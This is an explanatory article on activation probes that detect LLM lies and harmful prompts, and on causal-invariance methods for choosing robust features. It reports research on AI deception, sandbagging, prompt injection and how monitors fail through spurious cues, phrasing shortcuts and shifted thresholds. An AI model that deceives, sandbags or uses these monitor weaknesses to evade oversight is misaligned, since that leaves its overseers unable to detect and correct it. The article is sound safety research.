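# Using invariance across environments to tell robust internal features from spurious ones

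## Activation monitors and the features they rely on

While a large language model writes a reply, it computes long lists of numbers that never appear in the text. An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads some of those numbers and raises an alarm when they resemble the ones produced during some unwanted behaviour, such as lying to a user or helping with a cyberattack. Monitors are appealing partly because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes the numbers anyway. Having a second, equally capable model check every conversation could double that cost. Google DeepMind runs such monitors on user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these monitors and reports that they are fragile under distribution shift, when the data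 they are used on differ from the data they were trained on.

A common explanation is that the classifier picked up the wrong cue. Recorded lies differ from recorded honest answers in more than one way, and training that only minimizes error will use whichever difference predicts the label. Causal invariance methods try to find the cues that will keep working. They compare datasets collected under different conditions and keep the cues whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

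### From activations to alarms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on activations to predict a label. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

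score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A linear monitor scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its values and adding a constant. To score a whole answer, developers often average over its tokens. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until, for example, examples labelled "lie" score high and honest ones score low. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Only the training labels connect this direction with deception, so it could equally reflect anything else that varied with those labels.

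A feature, in what follows, is any number read from the activations. The projection on a direction is one kind. Another comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few units from a large learned dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE first maps the activation z to a much longer list of unit values h(z), nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ẑ from the units that are active. Its training minimizes

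‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the total activity of the units. A larger α leaves fewer units active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some of the resulting units look easy to name: Anthropic found one in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that responds to sycophantic praise. The names are people's summaries of the texts that activate a unit, though, so a unit with the name "deception" needs testing as much as a probe with that name does.

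Researchers mostly judge a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information about the label but ranks the cases the wrong way round.

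A monitor is a probe with a fixed alarm threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm. AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few unsafe cases at a low false positive rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used probes to predict whether an AI agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction would carry it out. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each case contained ten attempts, and a false alarm on any of them counted as a false alarm for the whole case. If attempts were independent, a 5% rate per attempt would produce a false alarm in 40% of cases, so the threshold had to be very high, in a range that has little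 effect on AUROC. The test is small (Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases), but the same arithmetic applies to any agent that gets several tries at a task.

A monitor's threshold can also become unsuitable even when its scores still rank examples well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while updating the underlying language models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. An update that raised every score by the same amount could push more negative examples over the threshold without changing the ranking. So even a monitor that relies on the right feature may need a new threshold when conditions change.

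### One monitor, two possible features

A monitor meant to detect lies could rely on either of two features of the model's activations. Feature A is high when the answer contradicts what the model represents as true, and feature B is high when the answer disobeys an instruction. If the model is told to be truthful in every training conversation, the answers that disobey this instruction are exactly the lies, so A and B agree throughout training. They differ when an operator instructs the model to lie, for instance to tell customers that a discontinued part is still in stock, because the lie then makes A high but not B.

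| Situation | A: contradicts what the model holds true | B: disobeys an instruction | Monitor relying on A | Monitor relying on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be truthful, lies | yes | yes | alarm | alarm |
| Told to be truthful, answers truthfully | no | no | silent | silent |
| Told to lie, lies | yes | no | alarm | silent |
| Told to lie, answers truthfully | no | yes | silent | alarm |

The training data contain only the top two rows, where the two monitors behave identically. In a simple case, which monitor training produces depends on which feature is larger. Suppose both features take the value +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", they lie along perpendicular directions, and the activation carries B at three times the size of A. The score is then w_A·A + 3w_B·B, and on the training data only the sum w_A + 3w_B matters. Standard training also penalizes the sum of squared weights. If w_A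 + 3w_B must equal 1, the penalty is smallest at w_A = 0.1 and w_B = 0.3, so B supplies nine tenths of the score. An instructed lie then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the monitor confidently classifies it as honest.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this situation perfect aliasing. Two candidate labels agree on all the training data, so the data can't show which one the probe measures. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to every rival, and then fitted a probe on ally conversations alone. On rival conversations, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006, an almost perfect reversal. The truth was still readable from the same activations, since a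 probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples to learn from. Further testing with allies could not have distinguished two probes for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which both classified unseen ally conversations without error but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

Data from a different environment would tell robust features from spurious ones. An environment here is a dataset collected or built under one set of conditions, in which the label means the same as it does elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a training method of that name, contains the standard illustration. An image classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. It then fails on cows at the beach. If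 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable cue. The common practice of shuffling the two collections together removes this information.

The same reasoning applies to the lie monitor. Suppose half the answers in each of two environments are lies, and 90% of the answers with a high B are lies in one environment but only 60% in the other. If we pool equal numbers of high-B answers from each, 75% are lies, so B looks like a decent predictor. Looking at each environment separately shows that B's relation to the label changes. If 95% of the answers with a high A are lies in both environments, A is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label was the same in the environments tested. Invariance is stricter, because the relation must hold in every environment of interest, including untested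 ones. B is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in some environments, but its relation to the label changes or reverses in others that matter.

### How well lie probes carry over

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple data and tested them on more realistic behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The tests included concealing insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. That false positive rate was measured on chat data unrelated to deception, so it may not hold for honest answers in tense situations where deception would have been possible. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider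 the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

The training data also allow the probe to rely on a feature like B. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of the two training sets puts the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. Only the instruction differs between the two classes. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this and other published probes on the same 70-billion-parameter model and found that many tracked instruction compliance more closely than truth.

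A 2026 replication of the method had much less encouraging results. It covered five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of the original datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging). For each model, it trained one probe per dataset and tested that probe on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 cross-dataset tests, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 across the five models, which means they usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. Reversing the sign of the score would have fixed these probes for that dataset, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which users of a monitor usually lack.

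The two sets of results are less comparable than they appear. The replication reproduced the published AUROC values exactly from the released scores, but its own models were far smaller and did not write the answers. They processed text from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the labels described that larger model's behavior. A small model reading another model's lie may have nothing resembling a lie in its own activations. The replication also averaged activations over the entire response, including reasoning that the original scoring left out. In a follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter model, the AUROC for transfer from role-playing to sandbagging was 0.221 with the whole response and 0.577 with only the last four tokens.

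Both results can therefore be true. The replication shows that a probe can score well within one dataset and have a useless or reversed score on the next, but it does not show that the original probe fails on the original model. A possible clue to why scores differ between datasets is that even the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more within the sandbagging data, which is suspiciously high for so small a model. Format is an obvious candidate, because the sandbagging answers are multiple-choice and the role-playing ones are free dialogue, but the experiment did not isolate the feature responsible.

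### What probes for malicious prompts had learned

The evidence about which features monitors rely on is more direct for monitors that flag harmful requests than for those that flag lies. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious from benign prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the training datasets, but caught only between 0 and 43% of the prompts in two other datasets containing only harmful requests. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B went from 99.4% accuracy to catching fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

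To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences. It was 84 to 100% accurate on the original datasets. A classifier can therefore do well on these tests without a concept of harm, although this does not prove that the probes rely on wording.

In the more telling control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as benign, apparently because the sentences were still built like malicious prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to break up that phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes had also learned trigger words. They gave false alarms on 40 to 80% of safe questions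 with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the language models themselves answered correctly at least 96% of the time on the four datasets tried.

These controls are strong evidence that phrasing and vocabulary caused many of the false alarms. They are weaker evidence about missed attacks, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions and never rewrote a harmful request in innocent phrasing. The word substitutions also produced some odd English, which may itself have affected the probes. And accuracy depends on a threshold, so part of the collapse on new datasets could come from scores shifting together, as they did after the model updates above. The drop may be smaller when measured by AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin,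 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers for malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on datasets left out of training. Fomin also found that dataset-specific shortcuts among SAE features did not account for the loss, so spurious features are probably not the whole explanation for poor transfer.

Still, these probes depend on phrasing as the lie monitor depends on feature B. Phrasing correlated with the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and high accuracy on the training datasets did not show this. Wang and colleagues found the dependence by testing trained probes on prompts designed to expose it. Could comparing environments reveal that a feature like B is unreliable before anyone deploys the monitor?

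## What invariance across environments can guarantee

Comparing environments can expose a feature like B before deployment, but only if the environments differ in something that changes B's relation to lying. The theory of causal invariance describes which features survive such a comparison and what the environments must be like for survival to be informative. Its main theorems concern variables that researchers have already listed and measured, such as gene activity, and the prospects for extending them to activations are mostly poor.

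### The causal argument

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term U:

X_i := f_i(direct causes of X_i, U_i)

Y := f_Y(direct causes of Y, U_Y)

Here Y is the label, the X_i are features, and the noise terms are independent of each other. The sign ":=" shows the direction of causation, so if X₁ appears in the equation for Y, changing X₁ changes Y, but changing Y directly does not change X₁. An intervention alters one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. Each environment is the data produced under some set of interventions.

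The argument needs one strong assumption, that no environment intervenes on the equation for Y. Environments may change how often the direct causes take each value. But given those values, f_Y and the noise distribution determine the distribution of Y, and neither changes between environments. So P(Y | direct causes of Y) is the same in every environment.

Other sets of features have no such protection, as a toy model from Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, makes clear:

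X₁ := U₁

Y := X₁ + U_Y

X₂ := Y + I + U₂

Each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1, and I is a constant that differs between environments. X₁ is a cause of the label Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y that the environment disturbs. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ in every environment. The best prediction from both features is (X₁ + X₂ − I)/2, which halves the variance of the error but depends on I. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + Var(I)), which shrinks as the environments become more varied but never reaches zero. If I has mean 0 and variance 8 in training, the weight is 0.1, and predictions in a new environment with I = 50 would be off by 5 on average.

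Feature B has the same structure as X₂. Whether an answer disobeys an instruction depends on whether the answer is a lie and on what the instruction was. B is therefore an effect of lying that the instruction also affects, and the instruction corresponds to I.

### The ICP guarantee

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) runs the argument backwards. If the direct causes predict the label in the same way everywhere, a search for sets of features with this property should turn them up. The procedure comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, and has three steps:

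1. For every subset S of the features, test whether P(Y | S) is the same in all environments.
2. Accept the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the features that belong to every accepted set.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature is a direct cause of the label. This is because the set of direct causes is invariant, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. When it is accepted, it is one of the sets whose intersection is reported, so every reported feature belongs to it. The user doesn't need to know which variables each environment disturbed, but has to avoid forming environments by sorting the data on the label or on anything the label affects.

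ICP may also report no causes. Suppose two environments in the toy model differ only in I. The set {X₁} passes, but so does the empty set, because the overall distribution of Y is the same in both environments. The intersection of these two sets is empty, so ICP reports nothing. A third environment that raises the average of X₁ also raises the average of Y, so the empty set fails and ICP reports X₁. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so every set passes and ICP never reports a cause. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP can identify.

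In 100 simulated scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept false selections to about the guaranteed 5%, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some scenarios. But ICP is cautious, and it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for a rival that exploits non-Gaussian noise. If ICP selects no features, that does no harm to someone choosing features for a monitor, but it doesn't help them either. It could mean that all the features are spurious, or that they are all fine but the environments are too similar for ICP to identify them.

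### Which sets pass

ICP's guarantee covers the intersection of the accepted sets but doesn't describe the sets themselves. Patel (2026) characterizes them in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*. Under two conditions on the environments, a set is invariant if and only if it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of the label's direct or indirect effects. The set of direct causes is therefore the smallest invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets.

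The condition that Patel calls descendant activation rules out effects of the label. It requires that, for every set S containing such an effect, P(Y | S) differs between at least two environments. This usually holds if, for each effect, some environment disturbs a step on the causal path from the label to that effect. When the condition fails, some set containing an effect passes the invariance test. If I never changes in the toy model, for example, {X₁, X₂} passes, and it looks like the better choice because it predicts more accurately. B passes for the same reason when all the datasets contain the same instruction.

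An effect of Y that passes the invariance test may still be worth using as a predictor. If the toy model also has a feature X₃ := Y + U₃, with no I in its equation, the best prediction from X₁ and X₃ is (X₁ + X₃)/2 in every environment, and it is as accurate as the prediction from X₁ and X₂. Pfister and colleagues call the best set of this kind the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes and may add effects that no environment disturbs, as well as other variables that help predict Y from those effects. They proved that this set gives the smallest squared error among predictors that generalize to unseen environments. The proof covers new environments that disturb the same variables as before, possibly more strongly. It doesn't cover an environment that disturbs X₃ for the first time, which is the case a monitor's developers have most reason to worry about.

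Patel's other condition, parent activation, requires that for every set S that leaves out a direct cause, P(Y | S) differs between at least two environments. When it fails, sets that are too small pass, as the empty set did when only I changed. Shifting every cause is not always enough to meet the condition. If the label's equation levels off at high values, a large shift in one cause can push the label onto the flat part, where the other causes no longer affect it. For example, if a jailbreak made a model comply almost every time, the other causes of compliance would barely matter. In Patel's simulations, the overlap between the causes ICP reported and the true causes (1 is a perfect match) was 0.41 when parent activation held, 0.15 when it held weakly and 0.03 when it failed. In the last case, the reports were mostly empty rather than wrong, which is safer.

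Even when both conditions hold, passing is weak evidence about any one member of a set. Once the direct causes are known, a variable that isn't an effect of the label adds no information about the label. Adding such a variable to the direct causes doesn't change the prediction in any environment, so the enlarged set always passes. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the temperature when someone photographed a cow or a camel. Including it slightly reduces precision and creates no bias. In Patel's simulations with eight features and three causes, 92 to 100% of the sets formed by adding such a variable to the causes passed.

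A direct cause can also fail an invariance test when tested alone, because invariance is a property of sets of features, not of individual features. If a label has two direct causes, its relation to either one alone generally changes when an environment shifts the other. Testing features one at a time, which most people would try first on a monitor, can therefore reject a genuine cause and accept a harmless feature that is not a cause.

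### The cost of searching

ICP tests every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have about a million subsets and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, so it's widely believed that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The result holds even with only two environments, linear relations and perfect knowledge of the correlations in each environment, which means more data wouldn't help. It also holds when the environments are informative enough to single out the right answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from having too many possible solutions.

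This is a worst-case result about finding a set. Checking a proposed set in the linear setting takes only one regression per environment. In practice, candidate sets for monitors have to come from something other than exhaustive search, since a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units has 134 million pairs of units, and even more sets of three. Patel's method first shortlists features by how well they predict the label and then tests small subsets of the shortlist, so it cannot recover a cause that misses the shortlist. Gu and colleagues propose a penalty that grows with how much a feature makes predictions vary across environments, which can find the causes efficiently if the features have a simple enough structure.

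### Causes and effects in a monitor

All of this treats the direct causes of the label as the features worth finding. Many monitors have labels with no causes among the activations. A request for help with a bomb is harmful before the model reads it, so whatever the model computes about it is an effect. The same goes for a model that reads a transcript in which somebody else lied. (If the label is an annotator's verdict, the verdict doesn't literally cause the activations either. Both come from the text.)

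Some probes predict whether an answer will be a lie from the activations before the answer begins. The features they use may be causes of the lie but can't be effects of it, because they come first. The same is true of the probes that predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction. Averaging activations over all the tokens of an answer mixes causes with effects, because activations at early tokens help produce the lie, while those at later tokens partly reflect the model processing what it has just written.

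Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, call a problem anti-causal when the label causes the features. In such problems, a predictor restricted to causes of the label has no features to use. If lies are equally common in every environment, the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP identifies no causes. If their frequency changes, something has intervened on the label, which ICP assumes does not happen, so its guarantee no longer holds. The empty set then fails the test, but a feature that tracked the label perfectly would still pass, and ICP could report it as a cause although it is an effect. Good features that make some errors can fail it.

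### Three kinds of stability

Suppose feature A fires on 80% of lies and 20% of honest answers in every environment. In an environment where half the answers are lies, it fires on 40 lies and 10 honest answers out of every 100, so 80% of the answers it flags are lies. Where only 10% of the answers are lies, it fires on 8 lies and 18 honest answers, so only 31% of the answers it flags are lies. A test that requires P(label | feature) to be the same across environments would reject the feature, even though it fires at the same rates on lies and honest answers in both.

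A feature C that causes lying can do the opposite. Suppose the model lies 80% of the time when C is on and 20% when it is off, and C is on in half the cases in one environment but only 10% in another. The same arithmetic applies with feature and label swapped.

| Quantity | A, where 50% are lies | A, where 10% are lies | C, on in 50% | C, on in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(label given feature): lies among cases where the feature is on | 80% | 31% | 80% | 80% |
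| P(feature given label): lies on which the feature is on | 80% | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| P(feature): all cases in which the feature is on | 50% | 26% | 50% | 10% |

"Invariance" can refer to any of the three rows. ICP and invariant risk minimization look for stability of the label given the feature. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, proposed a training method based on the feature given the label, specifically the predictor's average output for each label. They also list older methods that try to keep the distribution of the feature constant across environments. Keeping it constant would be a mistake for both A and C, because a feature that tracks lying should be on more often where there are more lies.

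Huh and Baidya assume that the label is equally common in every environment, which removes much of the conflict. If P(feature | label) and P(label) are both fixed, then so is P(label | feature). The earlier comparison of A and B could therefore use the share of lies among high-scoring answers, because half the answers were lies in both environments. In real data the assumption will often fail. Half the answers in a training set may be lies, while in use there may be only one lie per thousand answers, and an alarm from A would then be right about 0.4% of the time.

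When the base rate changes, a feature like A can be kept by adjusting the threshold, because its direction is still good. The odds that an alarm is right equal the ratio 80/20 multiplied by the prior odds of a lie, which fall from 1 to 1/9 when lies go from 50% to 10% of answers. In a probe trained by logistic regression, the correction is to lower the constant b by ln 9, or about 2.2, and leave the weights alone. The base rate doesn't affect the share of lies caught, the false positive rate or the AUROC, because they depend only on how the feature behaves on lies and on honest answers taken separately.

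Monitors should not always select features by their stability given the label, because that criterion rejects features like C, which are good causes of the label. More generally, when the label is an effect of the features, *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) gives no reason to expect P(features | label) to stay the same if the label becomes more or less common.

 The label becomes more or less common there precisely because the features have changed.

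The right test therefore depends on the direction of causation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives what must hold if a text classifier ignores a property Z that shouldn't affect its predictions. When the label causes the text, as a reviewer's opinion causes a film review, the classifier's score must be independent of Z among cases with the same label. When the text causes the label, as when readers vote a product review "helpful", and a hidden factor links Z to the label, the score must be independent of Z across all cases. The two requirements are generally incompatible.

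For the lie monitor, let Z be the instruction, and suppose 90% of answers are lies when the model is told to lie and 10% when it is told to be truthful. A fires on 80% of lies under either instruction, so it meets the requirement for labels that cause the features. B fails it because a lie always disobeys the instruction to be truthful and never disobeys the instruction to lie. But A fires on 74% of all answers under the instruction to lie and 26% under the instruction to be truthful, so a developer who required overall independence from Z would reject A. Meeting the appropriate requirement is necessary but not sufficient, since a predictor can meet it and still depend on Z in individual cases.

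Earlier causal methods allow an environment to change anything except the equation that determines the label, and only the label's direct causes are guaranteed to stay invariant under changes that broad. Jiang and Veitch allow changes only in a hidden factor that links the label to the unwanted property, so more features stay invariant, and effects of the label can be used too. Some restriction is unavoidable, because for any predictor one can construct an environment in which it does badly. A claim that a monitor's feature is invariant is therefore incomplete without a statement of which changes it covers.

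### Assumptions that activations break

ICP starts from a list of variables. In the yeast experiments that Peters and colleagues analysed, the variables were genes, and biologists had deleted known genes one at a time. An activation has no such list. The variables could be its coordinates, its projections on chosen directions or the units of a sparse autoencoder, and the choice can change the result. Suppose A is a direct cause of the label and B is a disturbed effect, so that {A} passes and {A, B} fails. If we instead describe the same activations by the sum A + B and the difference A − B, neither will generally pass alone, and the two together fail because they carry the same information as {A, B}. The invariant feature is still in the activations, but no subset of the new variables isolates it.

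Learning the variables from the data doesn't get around this. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proves that, when the causal features are hidden inside a raw input such as an image, data from several environments can fit more than one version of them equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The units of a sparse autoencoder may be easy to interpret without being unique or corresponding to real causes. Some methods provably recover concepts from pairs of texts in which the concepts change, but no method can separate two concepts that always change together, such as sentiment and topic if every pair changes both.

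Spreading one concept over several units can make each unit look unstable even when the units together are stable. Suppose one unit fires on 90% of false denials and another fires on 90% of invented facts. If denials make up half the lies in one environment and a tenth in another, and invented facts make up the rest, the denial unit fires on 45% of lies in the first and 9% in the second. Together, the two units catch 90% of lies in both. Patel also notes that, for any variable, environments can be compared only at values that occur in all of them. A sparse unit may never fire in one dataset, which leaves no firing values to compare.

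Hidden common causes are probably the most serious problem, because everything in an activation comes from the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues point out that a layer's activations may predict refusal only because some earlier concept drives both. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) shows that when there are hidden common causes, it is no longer enough for the environments to leave the label's equation alone. They must also leave alone the variables tied to the label through chains of such causes, and in some models no stable set exists.

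For example, suppose a request for role-play makes lies more likely and also raises a "fiction" feature F, which itself makes lies more likely. The request is not among the measured features, and one environment raises F in some other way, such as through a more literary style. No set of features then passes the invariance test, even though the way lies arise hasn't changed. A set without F fails because lies become more common when F rises, and a set with F fails because a given value of F now comes less often from a request for role-play.

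When ICP's assumptions fail and no set is invariant, it tends to return no features. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, even an intersection that includes a wrong feature contains only direct or indirect causes of the label and none of its effects. A developer who uses the most accurate set that passed, rather than the intersection, has no such protection.

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, proved that a base environment and two others are enough to recover an entire causal graph, even with complicated nonlinear relations. But they assume that there are no hidden common causes and no selection of cases, that every noise term shifts between environments, and that the noise terms can be recovered exactly from the observed variables. A sparse autoencoder computes tens of thousands of unit values from a few thousand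 numbers, so its units can't each have an independent source of noise, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Labels can also change meaning between datasets. One dataset may count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts what the model represents as true, and another if the model was following an instruction to deceive. In causal terms, this is an intervention on the equation for Y, so A can fail because of the labelling alone. Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set if it is invariant in all but a small number of environments, which partly remedies the problem when only a few are affected. This requires more environments than most studies of deception have, and it makes spurious sets easier to accept.

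A labelling mistake that every dataset shares is worse, because comparing the datasets won't reveal it. If annotators everywhere mark disobedience as lying, B will be invariant, and A will fail as soon as the instructions change.

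## Building environments for activation data

Existing datasets of lies and honest answers are rarely divided into environments, so anyone who wants to compare environments for a monitor usually has to build them. Ideally, the environments differ only in how the confounding concept relates to the label. This is difficult to achieve because a small change to a conversation tends to change several of its properties at once.

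### What to hold fixed and what to change

The label has to mean the same thing in every environment, which can be hard to ensure with role-play. If a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, some people would call that a lie and others acting. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model's default assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To find out what the persona says, they asked it each question five times, and they dropped questions where its answers disagreed with the facts. By this definition, the model playing a flat-earther is lying. They chose it because users read the same false statement whatever the model's reason. A developer who only wants to catch deliberate deception would need a different label, and probably different environments.

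The extraction method must also stay the same across environments, including the layer, the tokens and any averaging. Otherwise, a feature may look unstable only because it was measured differently. When Von Klinski and colleagues moved one probe from the last token of each statement to the marker that ends the model's turn, its AUROC on their data rose from 0.628 to 0.900 with the same training statements. The effect is not always so large. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of layer 2.7%.

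The link between the confounding concept and the label has to change across environments. Changing only how common the concept is isn't enough. If every answer in one dataset is terse and every answer in another is chatty, we can't measure how style relates to lying within either dataset, so we can't compare that relationship between them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how informative a set of environments is in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. For each feature, they calculate its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the smallest correlation from the largest. The measure is the median of these spreads. Feature B has a correlation of 1 with lying in an environment where the model is always told to be truthful and −1 in one where it is always told to lie, so its spread is 2, the largest possible. If B agreed with a balanced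 label in 90% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, the correlations would be about 0.8 and 0.6, and the spread would be only 0.2.

A smaller spread between environments can require far more data. In one setting that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the separation between environments, so a tenth of the separation requires a hundred times as many examples. With no separation, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. For a monitor, computing the spread for each suspected concept makes more sense than taking a median over thousands of activation coordinates, because a high median could hide one concept whose link to the label never changes.

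A third environment can still resolve an ambiguity that remains with two, as it did in the toy model for ICP. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives three simulated examples.

Environments also need to overlap in content. If all the instructed lies are about car parts and all the uninstructed lies are about insider trading, a feature that behaves differently in the two datasets may be responding to the topic. The cleanest design uses the same questions under every instruction, each with both a true and a false answer.

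*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026), which constructs environments for other kinds of classifier, such as ones that use gas sensor data, suggests two checks. First, the features should carry some information about which environment an example came from, since otherwise there are no differences between environments to penalize. Second, the environment should carry little information about the label, or the classifier can use it as a shortcut. Activations will probably pass the first check easily, because changing the system prompt affects everything the model computes afterwards. Datasets of lies tend to fail the second, since models mostly lie in conversations that push them to.

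### Sources of variation

Developers have several ways to produce environments, and each leaves some confounding concepts untouched.

| Environments made from | What changes | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Different datasets or topics | Many things at once, sometimes including the label's meaning | Cues that all the datasets share, and which cue caused a failure |
| Rewritten style, format or language | Wording and layout, with the content kept | Instructions, roles and other context |
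| Changed system prompt or persona | What the model has been told to do or be | Cues in the answer itself |
| The model's own text and supplied text | How likely the model was to write the text | Cues present in both kinds of text |
| Base, chat and fine-tuned versions of a model | How the model processes a given text | Every correlation contained in the texts |

Separate datasets come closest to the variety of data a monitor handles in use, and probes sometimes transfer between them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes trained on synthetic conversations generalized robustly to varied real-world data. But counting datasets can overstate the number of environments. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on five datasets of sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with the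 user. The datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, so the five datasets may provide little more than two environments for exposing spurious features.

Varying only the topic achieves even less. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on factual statements that Gemma 2 9B had apparently made after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. They varied the wording of both instructions and used eleven sets of facts in addition to the original. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. This is unsurprising, since only the instruction distinguished the honest class from the deceptive one. Still, a developer who collected a dozen topics under one pair of instructions would have a dozen nearly identical environments.

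A language model can easily rewrite answers in another style or language, which keeps their content almost identical across environments. The rewrites can also serve as extra training data. Paraphrasing is a good way to find probes that depend on phrasing, like the ones for malicious prompts. It can't expose feature B, because an answer that disobeys an instruction still disobeys it after being paraphrased.

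Changing the system prompt does affect B. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. For each of ten test datasets, at least one of these pairs produced a better probe than the standard one. The largest gain, from an AUROC of 0.374 to 0.697, was on questions that the model could answer correctly but had a reason to lie about. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the comparison used the test data to pick the best of many probes. They still show how much a probe's behaviour depends on a prompt that most developers would choose once and never vary.

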